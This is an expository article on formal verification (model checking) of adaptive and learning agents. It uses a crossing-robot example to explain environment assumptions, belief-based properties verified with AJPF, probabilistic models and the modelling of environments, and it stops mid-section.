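# Model checking adaptive and learning agents, and the problem of modelling their environment

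## What model checking proves about a system that adapts

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system has a precisely stated property. A program, the model checker, searches every state that the model can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, published the first papers on the method around 1981. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), chip designers now use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011, first published in 2000) describes a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes in which a model checker found an error that would have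 made the shaking worse.

A chip does not change after it is designed, and it connects to the rest of the machine through a well-defined interface. A learning agent, however, may change after it is checked, and it acts among people, vehicles and other agents that nobody specified. A proof about such an agent therefore relies on a description of the agent that may go out of date and a description of its surroundings that nobody can make complete. The value of that proof depends on details of how model checking works, so those come first.

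### States, steps and joint states

The model is a transition system, consisting of a set of states, the starting states among them, and the permitted steps between them. In *An introduction to model checking*, Merz defines a run as an endless sequence of permitted steps from a starting state, and calls a state reachable if some run passes through it. The model is nondeterministic if it permits several steps from one state without specifying which will happen. The checker has to consider every option, so a "yes" covers all of them.

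Take a robot that has to get over a crossing which people also use. The robot is in one of three states, WAIT, CROSS or DONE. From WAIT it may stay where it is, or it may start across, but only if the person is AWAY at that moment. Crossing takes one step, so CROSS always leads to DONE, and DONE always leads back to WAIT. The person is AWAY, NEAR or IN the crossing. At each step the person stays put or moves to an adjacent position: between AWAY and NEAR, or between NEAR and IN. The description of the person is the environment model, meaning the formal description of everything outside the verified agent that affects it. (Some authors say "domain model".)

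To study the robot and the person together, the checker forms the product of their models, a joint transition system in which the models run at once. Its states are pairs such as (WAIT, AWAY), and a joint step is possible when each model allows its own part of the step. Three robot states and three positions for the person make nine pairs. Gordon builds the same kind of product for two planetary rovers and a lander, with two, two and three states, which makes twelve combinations. Each added part multiplies the number of combinations, so the total grows exponentially. This growth, called state explosion, is the main computational obstacle in the field.

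### Always and eventually

The property also needs a formal language, usually temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two most common operators are "always", written □ or G, and "eventually", written ◇ or F. "Always" means that a condition holds now and at every later point of the run, and "eventually" means that it holds now or at some later point. A system satisfies a formula if every one of its runs does.

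An invariance property has the form □¬p, "p never happens". For the crossing it is □¬(CROSS ∧ IN): the robot is never on the crossing while the person is in it. A response property has the form □(p → ◇q), "whenever p happens, q eventually follows". Gordon gives the rovers one of each. The rover that ferries samples must never deliver to the lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The three plans are tiny, yet she doubts that most readers could tell by looking at them whether the two properties hold. (Her model checker found that they do.)

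Checking an invariance property is simple in principle. The checker starts from the initial states, collects every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and stops when nothing new turns up. If it meets a forbidden state on the way, it reports the path that led there. Here is what it finds when the crossing starts in (WAIT, AWAY):

| Joint state | Permitted next states |
|---|---|
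| (WAIT, AWAY) | (WAIT, AWAY), (WAIT, NEAR), (CROSS, AWAY), (CROSS, NEAR) |
| (WAIT, NEAR) | (WAIT, AWAY), (WAIT, NEAR), (WAIT, IN) |
| (CROSS, AWAY) | (DONE, AWAY), (DONE, NEAR) |
| (CROSS, NEAR) | (DONE, AWAY), (DONE, NEAR), (DONE, IN) |
| (WAIT, IN) | (WAIT, NEAR), (WAIT, IN) |
| (DONE, AWAY) | (WAIT, AWAY), (WAIT, NEAR) |
| (DONE, NEAR) | (WAIT, AWAY), (WAIT, NEAR), (WAIT, IN) |
| (DONE, IN) | (WAIT, NEAR), (WAIT, IN) |

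The first round of the search adds three states to the starting one, the second adds four, and the third adds none, so eight of the nine joint states are reachable. The ninth, (CROSS, IN), is the forbidden state. It does not appear in the right-hand column, so the invariance property holds.

Response properties take more work to check, because no single state violates them. Consider □(WAIT → ◇CROSS), "a waiting robot eventually gets to cross". A run violates this only if it goes on forever without a crossing after the robot starts waiting. In a finite model an endless run must eventually repeat a state, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the robot waits and never crosses. It finds one in which the person steps from AWAY to NEAR and stays there. The robot could also never start, since the model allows it to start but doesn't require it to. For the property to hold, a designer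 would have to make the robot start whenever the rule allows and assume that the person is AWAY infinitely often. The extra work also increases running time. In Merz's model of a lift serving six floors, the model checker SPIN takes about 10 seconds and 195,000 states to confirm two simple invariance-type conditions, but about 77 seconds and 288,000 states to confirm that the lift eventually answers each call to the first floor.

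### What a "yes" depends on

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task as

E, M ⊨ P

which reads: environment E together with system M satisfies property P. In the crossing, M is the robot, E is the person and P is the invariance property. Wing's own examples come from software: if M is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. The same three inputs appear under other letters in Seshia and colleagues and, earlier, in *Sciduction* (2012). Much of the older literature writes only M ⊨ P and leaves the environment inside M or out of sight, and the advantage of writing E separately is that it forces the verifier to state what the proof takes for granted.

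The checker does not examine whether E or P is correct, because it has access only to the description of the crossing. Wing says the verifier has to assume that both are correct, although people may amend E, P or M after a failed check. Merz points out that the error can run in both directions, because a "yes" about an approximate model does not guarantee that the real system is correct, and a counterexample may be an artefact of the approximation. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, says that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

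It is useful to ask which parts of the model a given proof uses, and the crossing is small enough to answer this by hand. The robot can enter CROSS only from WAIT, and only if the person is AWAY at that moment. One step later, the person is either still AWAY or NEAR. So the person is not IN when the robot reaches CROSS, and by the next step the robot has left.

The proof assumes that people never get from AWAY to IN in one step. This is an environment assumption, a statement about the environment on which a proof depends. If the person's model allows that step, the checker returns a counterexample of length one, from (WAIT, AWAY) to (CROSS, IN). The model also excludes the opposite step, from IN to AWAY, but the proof still holds if that step is added so that people can leave in a hurry. The proof also assumes that the robot crosses in one step. A robot that needs two steps can start when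 the person is AWAY, be halfway over when the person is NEAR, and still be there when the person walks in.

The model of the person is otherwise very permissive. It includes people who stand at the kerb forever and people who repeatedly move between NEAR and IN. It is deliberately an over-approximation, which permits everything the real thing can do and possibly more, so an invariance property that holds for all the modelled behaviour also holds for the real behaviour. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) describes the classical practice in these terms, with nondeterministic models that cover all possible behaviours of system and environment, and adds that in some settings it may be impossible to supply a faithful and precise enough environment model. Over-approximation also causes false alarms, and Seshia and colleagues expect so many for a car in rush-hour traffic that the check would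 be useless.

The crossing model over-approximates how real people behave, except for one restriction that the proof needs: a limit on how fast anyone approaches. A cyclist in the street may exceed that limit, which would make the assumption false even though the proof is correct.

### When steps have probabilities

It is often unrealistic to require that a bad event never happen, so it makes more sense to ask how likely it is. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each action. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which may be written or learned. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make, so the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain, in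 which every step is random.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys about twenty-five years of work with such models. The properties are still temporal logic formulas, but they now include numbers, such as a bound of 0.02 on the probability that a server takes more than a second to respond. Because an MDP leaves choices open, the checker can compute the worst or best case over every way of making them. The same methods can also search for a policy that meets the specification, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear shift towards that use, especially in robotics.

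Suppose that a person who is AWAY has a probability of 0.001 of moving to IN in a single step. The invariance property is then false, but the checker can still compute the probability of a meeting. Each time the robot starts, it has a 0.001 chance of meeting the person on the crossing. Over a hundred crossings, the chance of at least one meeting is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over an unlimited run, it is 1 for a robot that keeps crossing (provided that the person keeps going AWAY) and 0 for a robot that never leaves the kerb. These are the worst and best cases over all policies that obey the starting rule. The figure of 0.001 is an assumption in E, and it needs a source just as the assumption that the person never makes this move did.

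### Four kinds of adaptation

The word "adaptive" is used loosely. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls a system adaptive if it changes its behaviour through an active feedback process when the system or its environment changes. For verification, it helps to group adaptive systems by how the change in behaviour affects the model M.

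The mildest form of adaptation is parameter tuning, which changes some numbers in M but leaves its states and steps alone. The verifier can then treat those numbers as symbols and check a whole range of values in advance. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys methods for deciding whether all values in a given region satisfy the property and, if not, which do. It reports fully automatic analysis of models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. Suppose the robot starts with probability p whenever the person is AWAY, and tunes p to balance speed against patience. If nobody jumps from AWAY to IN, the invariance property holds for every p from 0 to 1, because tuning p never adds a step that the original model lacked. If people do jump once in a thousand steps, the risk at each such moment is 0.001 × p, so a limit of 0.0005 requires p ≤ 0.5.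 The robot may then tune p within that limit without a new check. But if it tunes its speed, it may end up needing two steps to cross, and the proof would no longer apply.

Other systems adapt by editing their plans. Gordon's agents have plans in the form of small transition systems, and learning adds, deletes or moves the steps or the conditions attached to them. If the lander's transmitter breaks, learning can delete the action "transmit". Such deletions are safe for an invariance property, because removing a permitted step cannot make a new state reachable. Additions can make new states reachable, including unsafe ones. If the robot changes its rule from "start when the person is AWAY" to "start when the person is AWAY or NEAR", perhaps because it has been losing time, the checker finds a two-step path to disaster: (WAIT, AWAY), (WAIT, NEAR), (CROSS, IN).

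The obvious remedy is to check again after each edit. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a manager program that checks plans, written as lists of rules, before every episode of operation. It builds a new model from the parameters it observes, blocks every action that the current rule list does not allow, and uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to compute a lower and an upper bound on the worst case for each requirement. It accepts the list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold. Otherwise it looks for a stored list that passes, then tries to generate a new one. If neither works, the adaptation fails. The result holds only for that episode and the parameters observed.

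A third possibility is a policy that is trained and then frozen. M no longer changes, so in principle one check is enough until somebody retrains the policy. But nobody wrote M down. In the crossing, a policy must determine whether to start when the person is AWAY, NEAR or IN. That gives eight fixed rules, and trying them all shows that exactly two satisfy P: the original rule and the rule of never starting. A trained network takes a camera image as input, so there are far too many cases to list, and AWAY becomes a judgement the network makes from pixels rather than a fact about the person. Seshia and colleagues consider modelling a deep network challenging "even if one 'freezes' the training process".

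If the policy keeps learning in use, the robot will be running a different policy next week from the one that was checked. Seshia and colleagues suggest either accounting for the learner's future changes in the verification or verifying incrementally while the system runs and changes. Taken literally, the first approach means putting the learner inside M. A joint state would then record where the robot is, where the person is and which of the eight rules is in force, which makes 72 combinations, and M would need steps for how experience replaces one rule with another. Many learners learn by trying actions out, and if any run leads the learner to try starting when the person is NEAR, the property can fail. The same construction is infeasible in practice for a network with millions of adjustable weights.

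The basic example already shows how to account for future changes with less work. The model allows the robot to start when the person is AWAY but does not require it to, so it covers a robot that always starts, one that never does, one that starts every third time, and one that changes its habits as it gathers experience. M is an over-approximation of the learner, and the single proof holds for every learner whose choices stay within the permitted steps, however it learns. The proof does not establish that the learner will stay within those steps. Something has to enforce this, which could be a shield, a component that is computed from a model and blocks or replaces actions that could violate the property.

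Regulators' usual methods are ill-suited to systems that keep learning in use. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that safety assurance in aviation assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. They also note that civil aviation had not yet used adaptive systems when they wrote. Ten years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes certification based on a snapshot taken before deployment as "poorly matched to the lifecycle of these systems".

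Learning changes M, but a guarantee can also lapse because E or P changes while M stays the same. If the city opens a cycle lane beside the crossing, the check no longer covers the robot, even though the robot has not changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes after which a claim about a deployed robot may no longer hold, including fine-tuning, online adaptation, a replaced sensor, a rearranged workspace and new kinds of users. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that experience in use, or a change in the law, may be a reason to revise the properties themselves.

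## Choosing the claim: correct decisions or safe outcomes

The wording of the property P determines how much of the environment E a proof has to model. Proving "The robot is never on the crossing while a person is in it" requires a model of how people move, because the claim is about the street. "The robot never starts while it believes that someone is near" is a claim about the robot's program, so the proof needs only a list of possible sensor readings and no model of people.

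In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) developed this option into a full method. They argue that the most important thing to verify about a complex autonomous system is that the agent in charge never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". Similarly, they replace ◇good with ◇B good, which means that the agent eventually believes the good thing has happened.

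*Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, gives a practical reason for verifying an agent's decisions rather than their outcomes. Nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. The paper also compares the agent to a human operator. We usually say that a person acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. Aircraft certification usually assumes, without checking, that a properly informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. A verifier can check the equivalent assumption about a program.

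The method also distinguishes deliberate from accidental danger. Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if it caused harm only because its beliefs were inaccurate. This distinction matters for assigning blame and helps engineers identify which part to repair, but the harm to the victim is the same in either case.

### Beliefs as entries in a program

The method requires an agent that stores its beliefs explicitly. Dennis and colleagues use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Beliefs are the information the agent has about itself and its surroundings, and this information may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

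Their programming language, Gwendolen, expresses behaviour as plans with a trigger, a guard and a body. A plan for the crossing robot might look like this:

`+!across : { B away } ← start`

The robot starts when it acquires the goal of getting across and believes that the person is AWAY. Here, an agent believes a statement if the language can derive it from the entries in the agent's belief base. An agent intends something if it has the goal and has selected a plan for achieving it. The property language adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions to ordinary temporal logic, so a verifier can write "whenever the robot starts, it believes that the person is AWAY".

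The checker is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a program model checker, which explores the executions of the actual program instead of a separate model of it. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) describes how it works. Interpreters for several agent languages run on a special Java virtual machine, which records every point where the execution could have gone differently and returns to try the alternatives. When the program requests a random number, the machine follows every possible result.

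Dennis and colleagues use this feature to represent the agent's environment. They read the code to find every perception the agent could receive, then write a small environment that supplies these perceptions at random. AJPF explores all the combinations, including absurd ones.

So the method still has an environment model, but it is a very coarse over-approximation of what the sensors can report, rather than of events in the street. It also has at least one restriction. To limit the search, the satellite study treats reasoning as instantaneous and lets perceptions change only when the agent acts. If a robot takes a noticeable time to decide, a person can walk up to the kerb in the meantime, and the search doesn't cover that case.

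*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) uses AJPF on the decision-making agent in each vehicle of a convoy because checking the real program matters for certification. However, AJPF is slow. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) calls AJPF's way of generating the model a significant bottleneck and proposes translating agents into input for the probabilistic checker PRISM instead. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still proposes AJPF for checking an agent's decisions, and notes that the check runs off-line and so does not slow the agent down.

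### Leaving the physics to a separate analysis

A satellite or a car also has quantities that change continuously, such as position, speed and fuel pressure. The traditional way to model these together with discrete decisions is a hybrid automaton, a transition system in which differential equations govern what happens inside each state. Dennis and colleagues object that the tools for checking hybrid automata scale badly as the decisions become more complex, and that a verifier must often treat the whole system as one unit.

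An alternative is to divide the system. A conventional controller handles the continuous part, the agent makes the high-level choices, and an "abstraction engine" between them turns measurements into statements such as "thruster x is broken". AJPF then proves that the agent satisfies a property φ if ψ holds, where ψ is an assumption about the rest of the system. For example, ψ might say that whenever the agent carries out a plan for reaching a position, it eventually believes it has arrived. If control engineers can show ψ by their own methods, φ follows for the agent and controller together. The theorem includes these assumptions explicitly, so readers can see them without examining the code of a simulation.

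*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) divides the verification work in the same way for a robot made of several modules. AJPF checks that the decision-making module satisfies its contract, meaning the guarantees it must provide to the other modules.

### Search and rescue

In the simplest of Dennis and colleagues' three scenarios, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

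Neither result implies that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they share a square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person does not move. An automatic theorem prover then derives from these assumptions and the AJPF result that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person could keep moving into squares the robot has just left.

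The same approach works for a pair of robots. AJPF proved separately that the searcher reports finding someone and that a second robot, the lifter, frees the person from the rubble after receiving a report. If every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. But if the lifter has to wait for its sensors to confirm that the rubble is gone, AJPF can prove only that the lifter will intend to free the person or already believes it has done so.

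### Satellites

The satellite study is a harder test, because the developers had written the program without verification in mind and had already tried it in simulation and on a physical test rig. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster fails. These are some of the run times, on a 2.8 GHz dual-core laptop:

| What AJPF proved (given the stated assumptions) | Failures or agents included | States | Time |
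|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | No thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| The same | Thruster x may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | Thrusters x, y and z may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader eventually believes the formation is a line | Four followers | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
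| Whenever the leader believes the formation is a square, it will eventually believe it is a line | Four followers | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Allowing failures in all three thrusters multiplied the number of states by about 500. Dennis and colleagues also wanted the stronger result in the second row for all three thrusters, but the extra assumptions made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time. Checking time depends only loosely on the number of states, because some states require much more logical inference than others. The multi-satellite checks also leave out thruster failures, corrupted messages and malicious agents.

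The best evidence that the method is useful is that it found errors testing had missed. For example, the agent had no proper response if it learned of a broken thruster after aborting a manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The developers added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues report another bug, in which a satellite that received new orders while returning to its path could try to move to two places at once. These are all mistakes in the decision logic, and finding them did not require a model of orbital mechanics.

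### Adaptive cruise control

The third scenario starts from a proof about the physics. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to show that cars avoid collisions if they obey certain rules. One rule lets a car accelerate only when the gap to the car in front is safe. The safe gap allows for the worst case, in which the follower accelerates as hard as it can for one reaction time and then brakes weakly, while the leader brakes as hard as it can.

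Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that obeys these rules but also tries to reach the speed limit, responds to the driver's pedals and follows the UK convention of keeping left except to overtake. AJPF proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, and changes lane only when it believes the change is safe. The search covered the case where the driver presses both pedals at once. So the extra goals do not make the agent break the rules that the physical proof depends on.

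The word "safe" links the two proofs. Suppose the code that calculates the safe gap omits the distance the car covers during its reaction time (30 metres at 30 metres per second with a one-second reaction time). The car would believe that some dangerous gaps were safe, and AJPF would still return "yes". Dennis and colleagues state that they assume the calculation is correct.

### The recommendation by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark

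This work reached a wider audience through Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They observe that AI systems, and robots in particular, operate in environments that their designers know only partly. Citing Dennis and colleagues, they write that it "may be practical" in such cases to verify that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modelling the real environment.

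The recommendation is cautious and doesn't name a specific architecture. Just before it, Russell and colleagues say that AI designs should be easier to verify if they are "componentized", with separate modules for functions such as predictive models, state estimates, policies and learning, so that guarantees about the parts combine into guarantees about the whole. They make this point separately from the one about knowledge, but the two are related, because a verifier can check decisions against what the agent knows only if an identifiable part of the agent holds that knowledge. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer document from the Future of Life Institute, repeats the recommendation but adds that software-engineering standards may be a better source of confidence in large AI systems than formal verification.

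### The crossing robot with a faulty sensor

The plan for the crossing robot makes the belief claim easy to prove. Suppose the sensor can report AWAY, NEAR or IN at every step, in any order, and the robot believes the latest report. Only one plan contains the action "start", and its guard requires the robot to believe that the person is AWAY. So the robot never starts while believing that someone is near, whatever people do.

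Now suppose that the person is NEAR and the sensor reports AWAY. The robot starts, the person steps forward, and the joint state becomes (CROSS, IN). The robot has still satisfied the belief claim at every step. The earlier model of the crossing ruled this out because the robot's rule referred to the person's actual position, which amounted to giving the robot a perfect sensor.

To prove from the belief claim that the crossing is safe, the verifier has to assume that the person is AWAY whenever the sensor reports AWAY. (The opposite error, reporting NEAR when the person is AWAY, only causes delay.) The proof still needs the two earlier assumptions, about how fast people approach and how long the robot takes to cross, so using the belief claim removes none of the assumptions on which the pedestrian's safety depends.

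The exact wording of a belief claim also matters. A robot that has its sensor unplugged and starts without checking satisfies "Never start while believing that someone is near", because it never believes that anyone is near. It violates "Start only while believing that the person is AWAY". Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula is stronger because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. Their cruise control property also has the stronger form.

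### Learned agents without explicit beliefs

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network can act autonomously while its reasons remain opaque, and say they have not considered learning in any detail. Their method requires stored items that the checker can query and a decision procedure over those items that it can run exhaustively. Whether a learned agent meets these requirements depends on which part of it was learned.

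If only the perception is learned, as with a network that classifies camera images as AWAY, NEAR or IN, the method applies unchanged, because AJPF already tries every report the network could make. But the robot can then become more dangerous while the proof remains valid. For example, further training for faster crossings could lead the network to report AWAY for people standing at the kerb, without any change to the decision program.

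Model checking could also cover an agent that learns new plans, as long as it stores them as plans. Dennis and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent could check a new plan against its safety constraints before adopting it. Because the checks take between ten seconds and more than an hour, this would suit occasional learning better than learning during a manoeuvre.

Agents built on language models are a borderline case. Many keep a written record of what they know, and Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, argue that such a record maps easily onto a belief base. The checker can query the record, but a network still decides how to act on it, and the network has no guards to inspect. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats these agents' structured plans and queued calls to software tools as their intentions,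 and proposes a filter that decides when a candidate goal becomes an intention. If the filter is an ordinary program, a verifier could prove that it never passes an action that the record marks as unsafe. The proof would cover only the filter, so an unsafe action could still pass if the record is wrong.

A network trained to go straight from images to motor commands has no stored beliefs. A verifier could train a second program to estimate, from the network's internal activity, whether the network represents the person as near. But the claim would then depend on the estimate being accurate and on the network using that information when it acts, and a proof about the decision logic would establish neither. It is more natural to state properties of such an agent's inputs and outputs, or of outcomes.

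### What each claim needs and covers

Fisher and colleagues divide a system's correctness into two questions: whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs, and how accurate those beliefs are. Their method addresses the first. It is worth using when somebody has already analysed the physics, as in the cruise control case, or when the concern is whether software can replace a human operator's judgement. Anyone who wants to claim that pedestrians will be safe still has to model the sensor, the robot's motion and the pedestrians.

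| | Correct decisions | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for the crossing | The robot starts only while it believes that the person is AWAY | The robot is never on the crossing while the person is in it |
| Needed from the agent | Explicit beliefs and a decision program that the checker can explore | A model that covers everything the agent may do, with or without beliefs |
| Needed from the environment | A list of possible sensor reports and of when they can change | A model of people's movements, the sensor and the robot's motion |
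| Errors it can reveal | Mistakes in the decision logic, for every combination of reports included | Those mistakes, plus sensor faults and physical effects that the model includes |
| Left open | Whether the beliefs are true and what the actions cause | Whether the environment model is true |
| Changes that call for a new check | A new plan, or a new kind of sensor report | Any change in the agent, the sensor or the street that the model does not cover |

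## Building a model of the environment

The hand-written model used so far for the person at the crossing has three positions and no one-step move from AWAY to IN, but nobody measured any of this. A verifier who has to vouch for a real robot must get E from an engineer's knowledge of the street, from recordings or, more recently, from a language model. These sources differ in how much effort they take and in which direction the resulting model tends to be wrong.

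### Allowing everything

The cheapest environment model permits any input at any time, so the verifier only has to list the inputs. In the crossing, this means that the person can move from any position to any position in a single step, which makes nine possible moves. The checker then returns the one-step counterexample mentioned earlier:

(WAIT, AWAY) → (CROSS, IN)

Changing the robot's rule doesn't help. Of the eight fixed rules, only the one that never starts is safe, because the person may be IN one step later whatever the robot sees.

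Somebody now has to decide whether this counterexample could happen. It describes a possible accident on a street with fast cyclists, but it is a false alarm on a path where everyone strolls.

Suppose the verifier decides it is a false alarm and restores the assumption that nobody gets from AWAY to IN in one step. Eight moves remain. The checker finds no path to (CROSS, IN), so it returns "yes".

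The verifier removed the alarm by deleting a move from the model, but the street itself has not changed. Deleting the move assumes a limit on how fast people approach. If NEAR covers a strip 3 metres wide and a step lasts 2 seconds, the verifier is assuming that nobody approaches at 1.5 metres per second or more, which some brisk walkers do. Widening the strip to 12 metres raises the limit to 6 metres per second, enough for joggers and slower cyclists. But the robot must then wait whenever anyone is within 12 metres, and on a busy street it may hardly ever cross. The verifier has also assumed that nobody gets out of a parked car inside the strip.

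### Extra behaviour and missing behaviour

An over-approximation is sound for "always" properties because every real run is also a run of the model. Response properties such as "a waiting robot eventually gets to cross" carry over in the same way, because they too must hold on every run. They fail on the model more often, though, since the extra runs tend to include people who stand at the kerb forever. Claims that something is possible do not carry over, because the only run in which the robot crosses may be one that the model added.

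A model that contains only real runs, but not all of them, is an under-approximation. A counterexample from it is a genuine problem (provided that the model of the robot is accurate), but a "yes" covers only the runs that somebody included. The difference is easy to see by checking two versions of the robot's rule against four models of the person:

| Model of the person | Moves allowed | Start when AWAY | Start when AWAY or NEAR |
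|---|---|---|---|
| May move anywhere | 9 | Violation in one step | Violation in one step |
| Anything except AWAY to IN | 8 | Holds | Violation in two steps |
| Adjacent positions only | 7 | Holds | Violation in two steps |
| Never steps onto the crossing | 4 | Holds | Holds |

The proof in the last row is false, because a robot that sets off while someone is standing at the kerb passes the check. All six other rules would pass too. An engineer could build this model by honest mistake, for example after watching the crossing on a quiet night.

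Hand-written models often include behaviour that never occurs in the real environment and omit behaviour that does. For example, a model may let people dawdle forever but never run. Such a model causes false alarms and still gives no guarantee, because a single missing move is enough to invalidate the argument for soundness.

### How much detail to include

Adding detail also increases the number of states. If ten people use the crossing and the model tracks each of them, the product has 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 joint states. The verifier can avoid this by recording only the position of the nearest person. If no individual can get from AWAY to IN in one step, the nearest person can't either, so the three-position model covers a crowd of any size. It doesn't distinguish between people, but this property doesn't depend on that. A property that required extra time for wheelchair users would need a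 more detailed model.

Seshia and colleagues explain why such choices are harder for AI systems than for the software that verifiers traditionally check. A device driver has a well-defined interface to its environment, so it is usually acceptable to let the environment do anything that a few logical constraints permit. For a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. This also limits the apparently unrestricted model above. It allows any move between AWAY, NEAR and IN, but it over-approximates the environment only with respect to the variables it includes, which do not cover ice on the road or a van blocking the camera.

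Seshia and colleagues treat human behaviour as a separate difficulty. Researchers have modelled people as nondeterministic or random processes, and have also tried to learn people's goals from what they do. Seshia and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the learned goals depends on which features of the situation the designer included and on the amount and quality of the data. They want guarantees about how accurately such models predict people, and they want the models to represent any uncertainty in their learned parameters.

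In their main proposal, introspective environment modelling, the designer starts from the system and works out what it must assume about its environment for its property to hold. The designer looks for assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs and that a human operator can understand. They prefer the weakest assumptions that suffice, but accept that a stronger one may be needed if the weakest is hard to monitor or explain. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object. Besides measuring distances, it might track traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles and the likely intentions of their drivers, and would then need to find a condition on those quantities that guarantees the minimum distance. They report that the approach has worked in simple cases.

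The crossing is one of those simple cases. The proof fails only if someone gets from AWAY to IN during the step in which the robot starts, so the weakest assumption that makes the proof work is that nobody does this during such a step. The robot can monitor this with its own camera. The stronger assumption, that nobody ever gets from AWAY to IN in one step, has the advantage that a city engineer could check it against traffic recordings before the robot exists.

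The other proposal is to gather data actively, by observing and interacting with real and simulated environments. Seshia and colleagues cite their own experiments, in which they used data from people driving in simulators to build models of drivers that were useful for verification. The latest revision of the paper adds a recommendation to use probabilities where they can be estimated reliably and nondeterminism everywhere else.

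### Environments that change during a run

Adaptive systems are built for changing conditions, so a fixed assumption about the environment suits them poorly. *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems* (Cordy, Classen and colleagues, 2013) puts the changes into the model. It describes the environment by yes-or-no features that can switch on or off during a run, such as whether a component has failed or an attacker has gained new powers. It describes the system's own reconfigurations in the same way. A joint state records what the system is doing, how it is configured and what the environment is currently like.

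This makes it possible to define a system as resilient if it can choose an adequate configuration for every change the environment can make. The requirements can also depend on the features. A satellite with a damaged solar panel is allowed to stop observing the aurora, but it still must not fall to Earth.

Cordy and colleagues use a small example of a router that can switch encryption on and off in an environment that may be safe or unsafe. Six ordinary states and two yes-or-no features give 24 combinations, and each further feature doubles the number. The router should never send an unencrypted message while the environment is unsafe, but it chooses a route in one step and sends the message in a later one. If the environment could become unsafe in between, a message already on the safe route would go out unencrypted, because the model has no encryption step on that route. They exclude this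 by stipulating that the environment doesn't change between routing and sending.

The stipulation resembles the one at the crossing, where the person must not get too far while the robot commits itself. Even with the changes modelled, the method still needs an assumption about their timing. It also requires the designer to foresee every kind of change, and it assumes the system can perceive the features and reconfigure instantly. The plan manager described earlier requires less foresight from the designer because it rebuilds its model before each episode.

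### Putting numbers on the environment

A purely nondeterministic model must either allow or forbid the jump from AWAY to IN, while an MDP can give it a probability.

Verifiers commonly write such models by hand in the input language of PRISM. *COOL-MC* (2026), which checks learned policies for managing stocks of blood platelets, describes the format: each command has a guard on the current state, an action label and a probabilistic update. One command for the person might be:

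`[step] person=AWAY -> 0.9:(person'=AWAY) + 0.099:(person'=NEAR) + 0.001:(person'=IN);`

The line is easy to write, but it assumes much more than the nondeterministic version. It gives three exact probabilities, whereas the earlier model needed only a list of possible moves. It also makes the chance of a jump the same at every step, whatever happened before. If most cyclists pass when the local school lets out, 0.001 may be correct on average but far too low for a robot that delivers at that hour.

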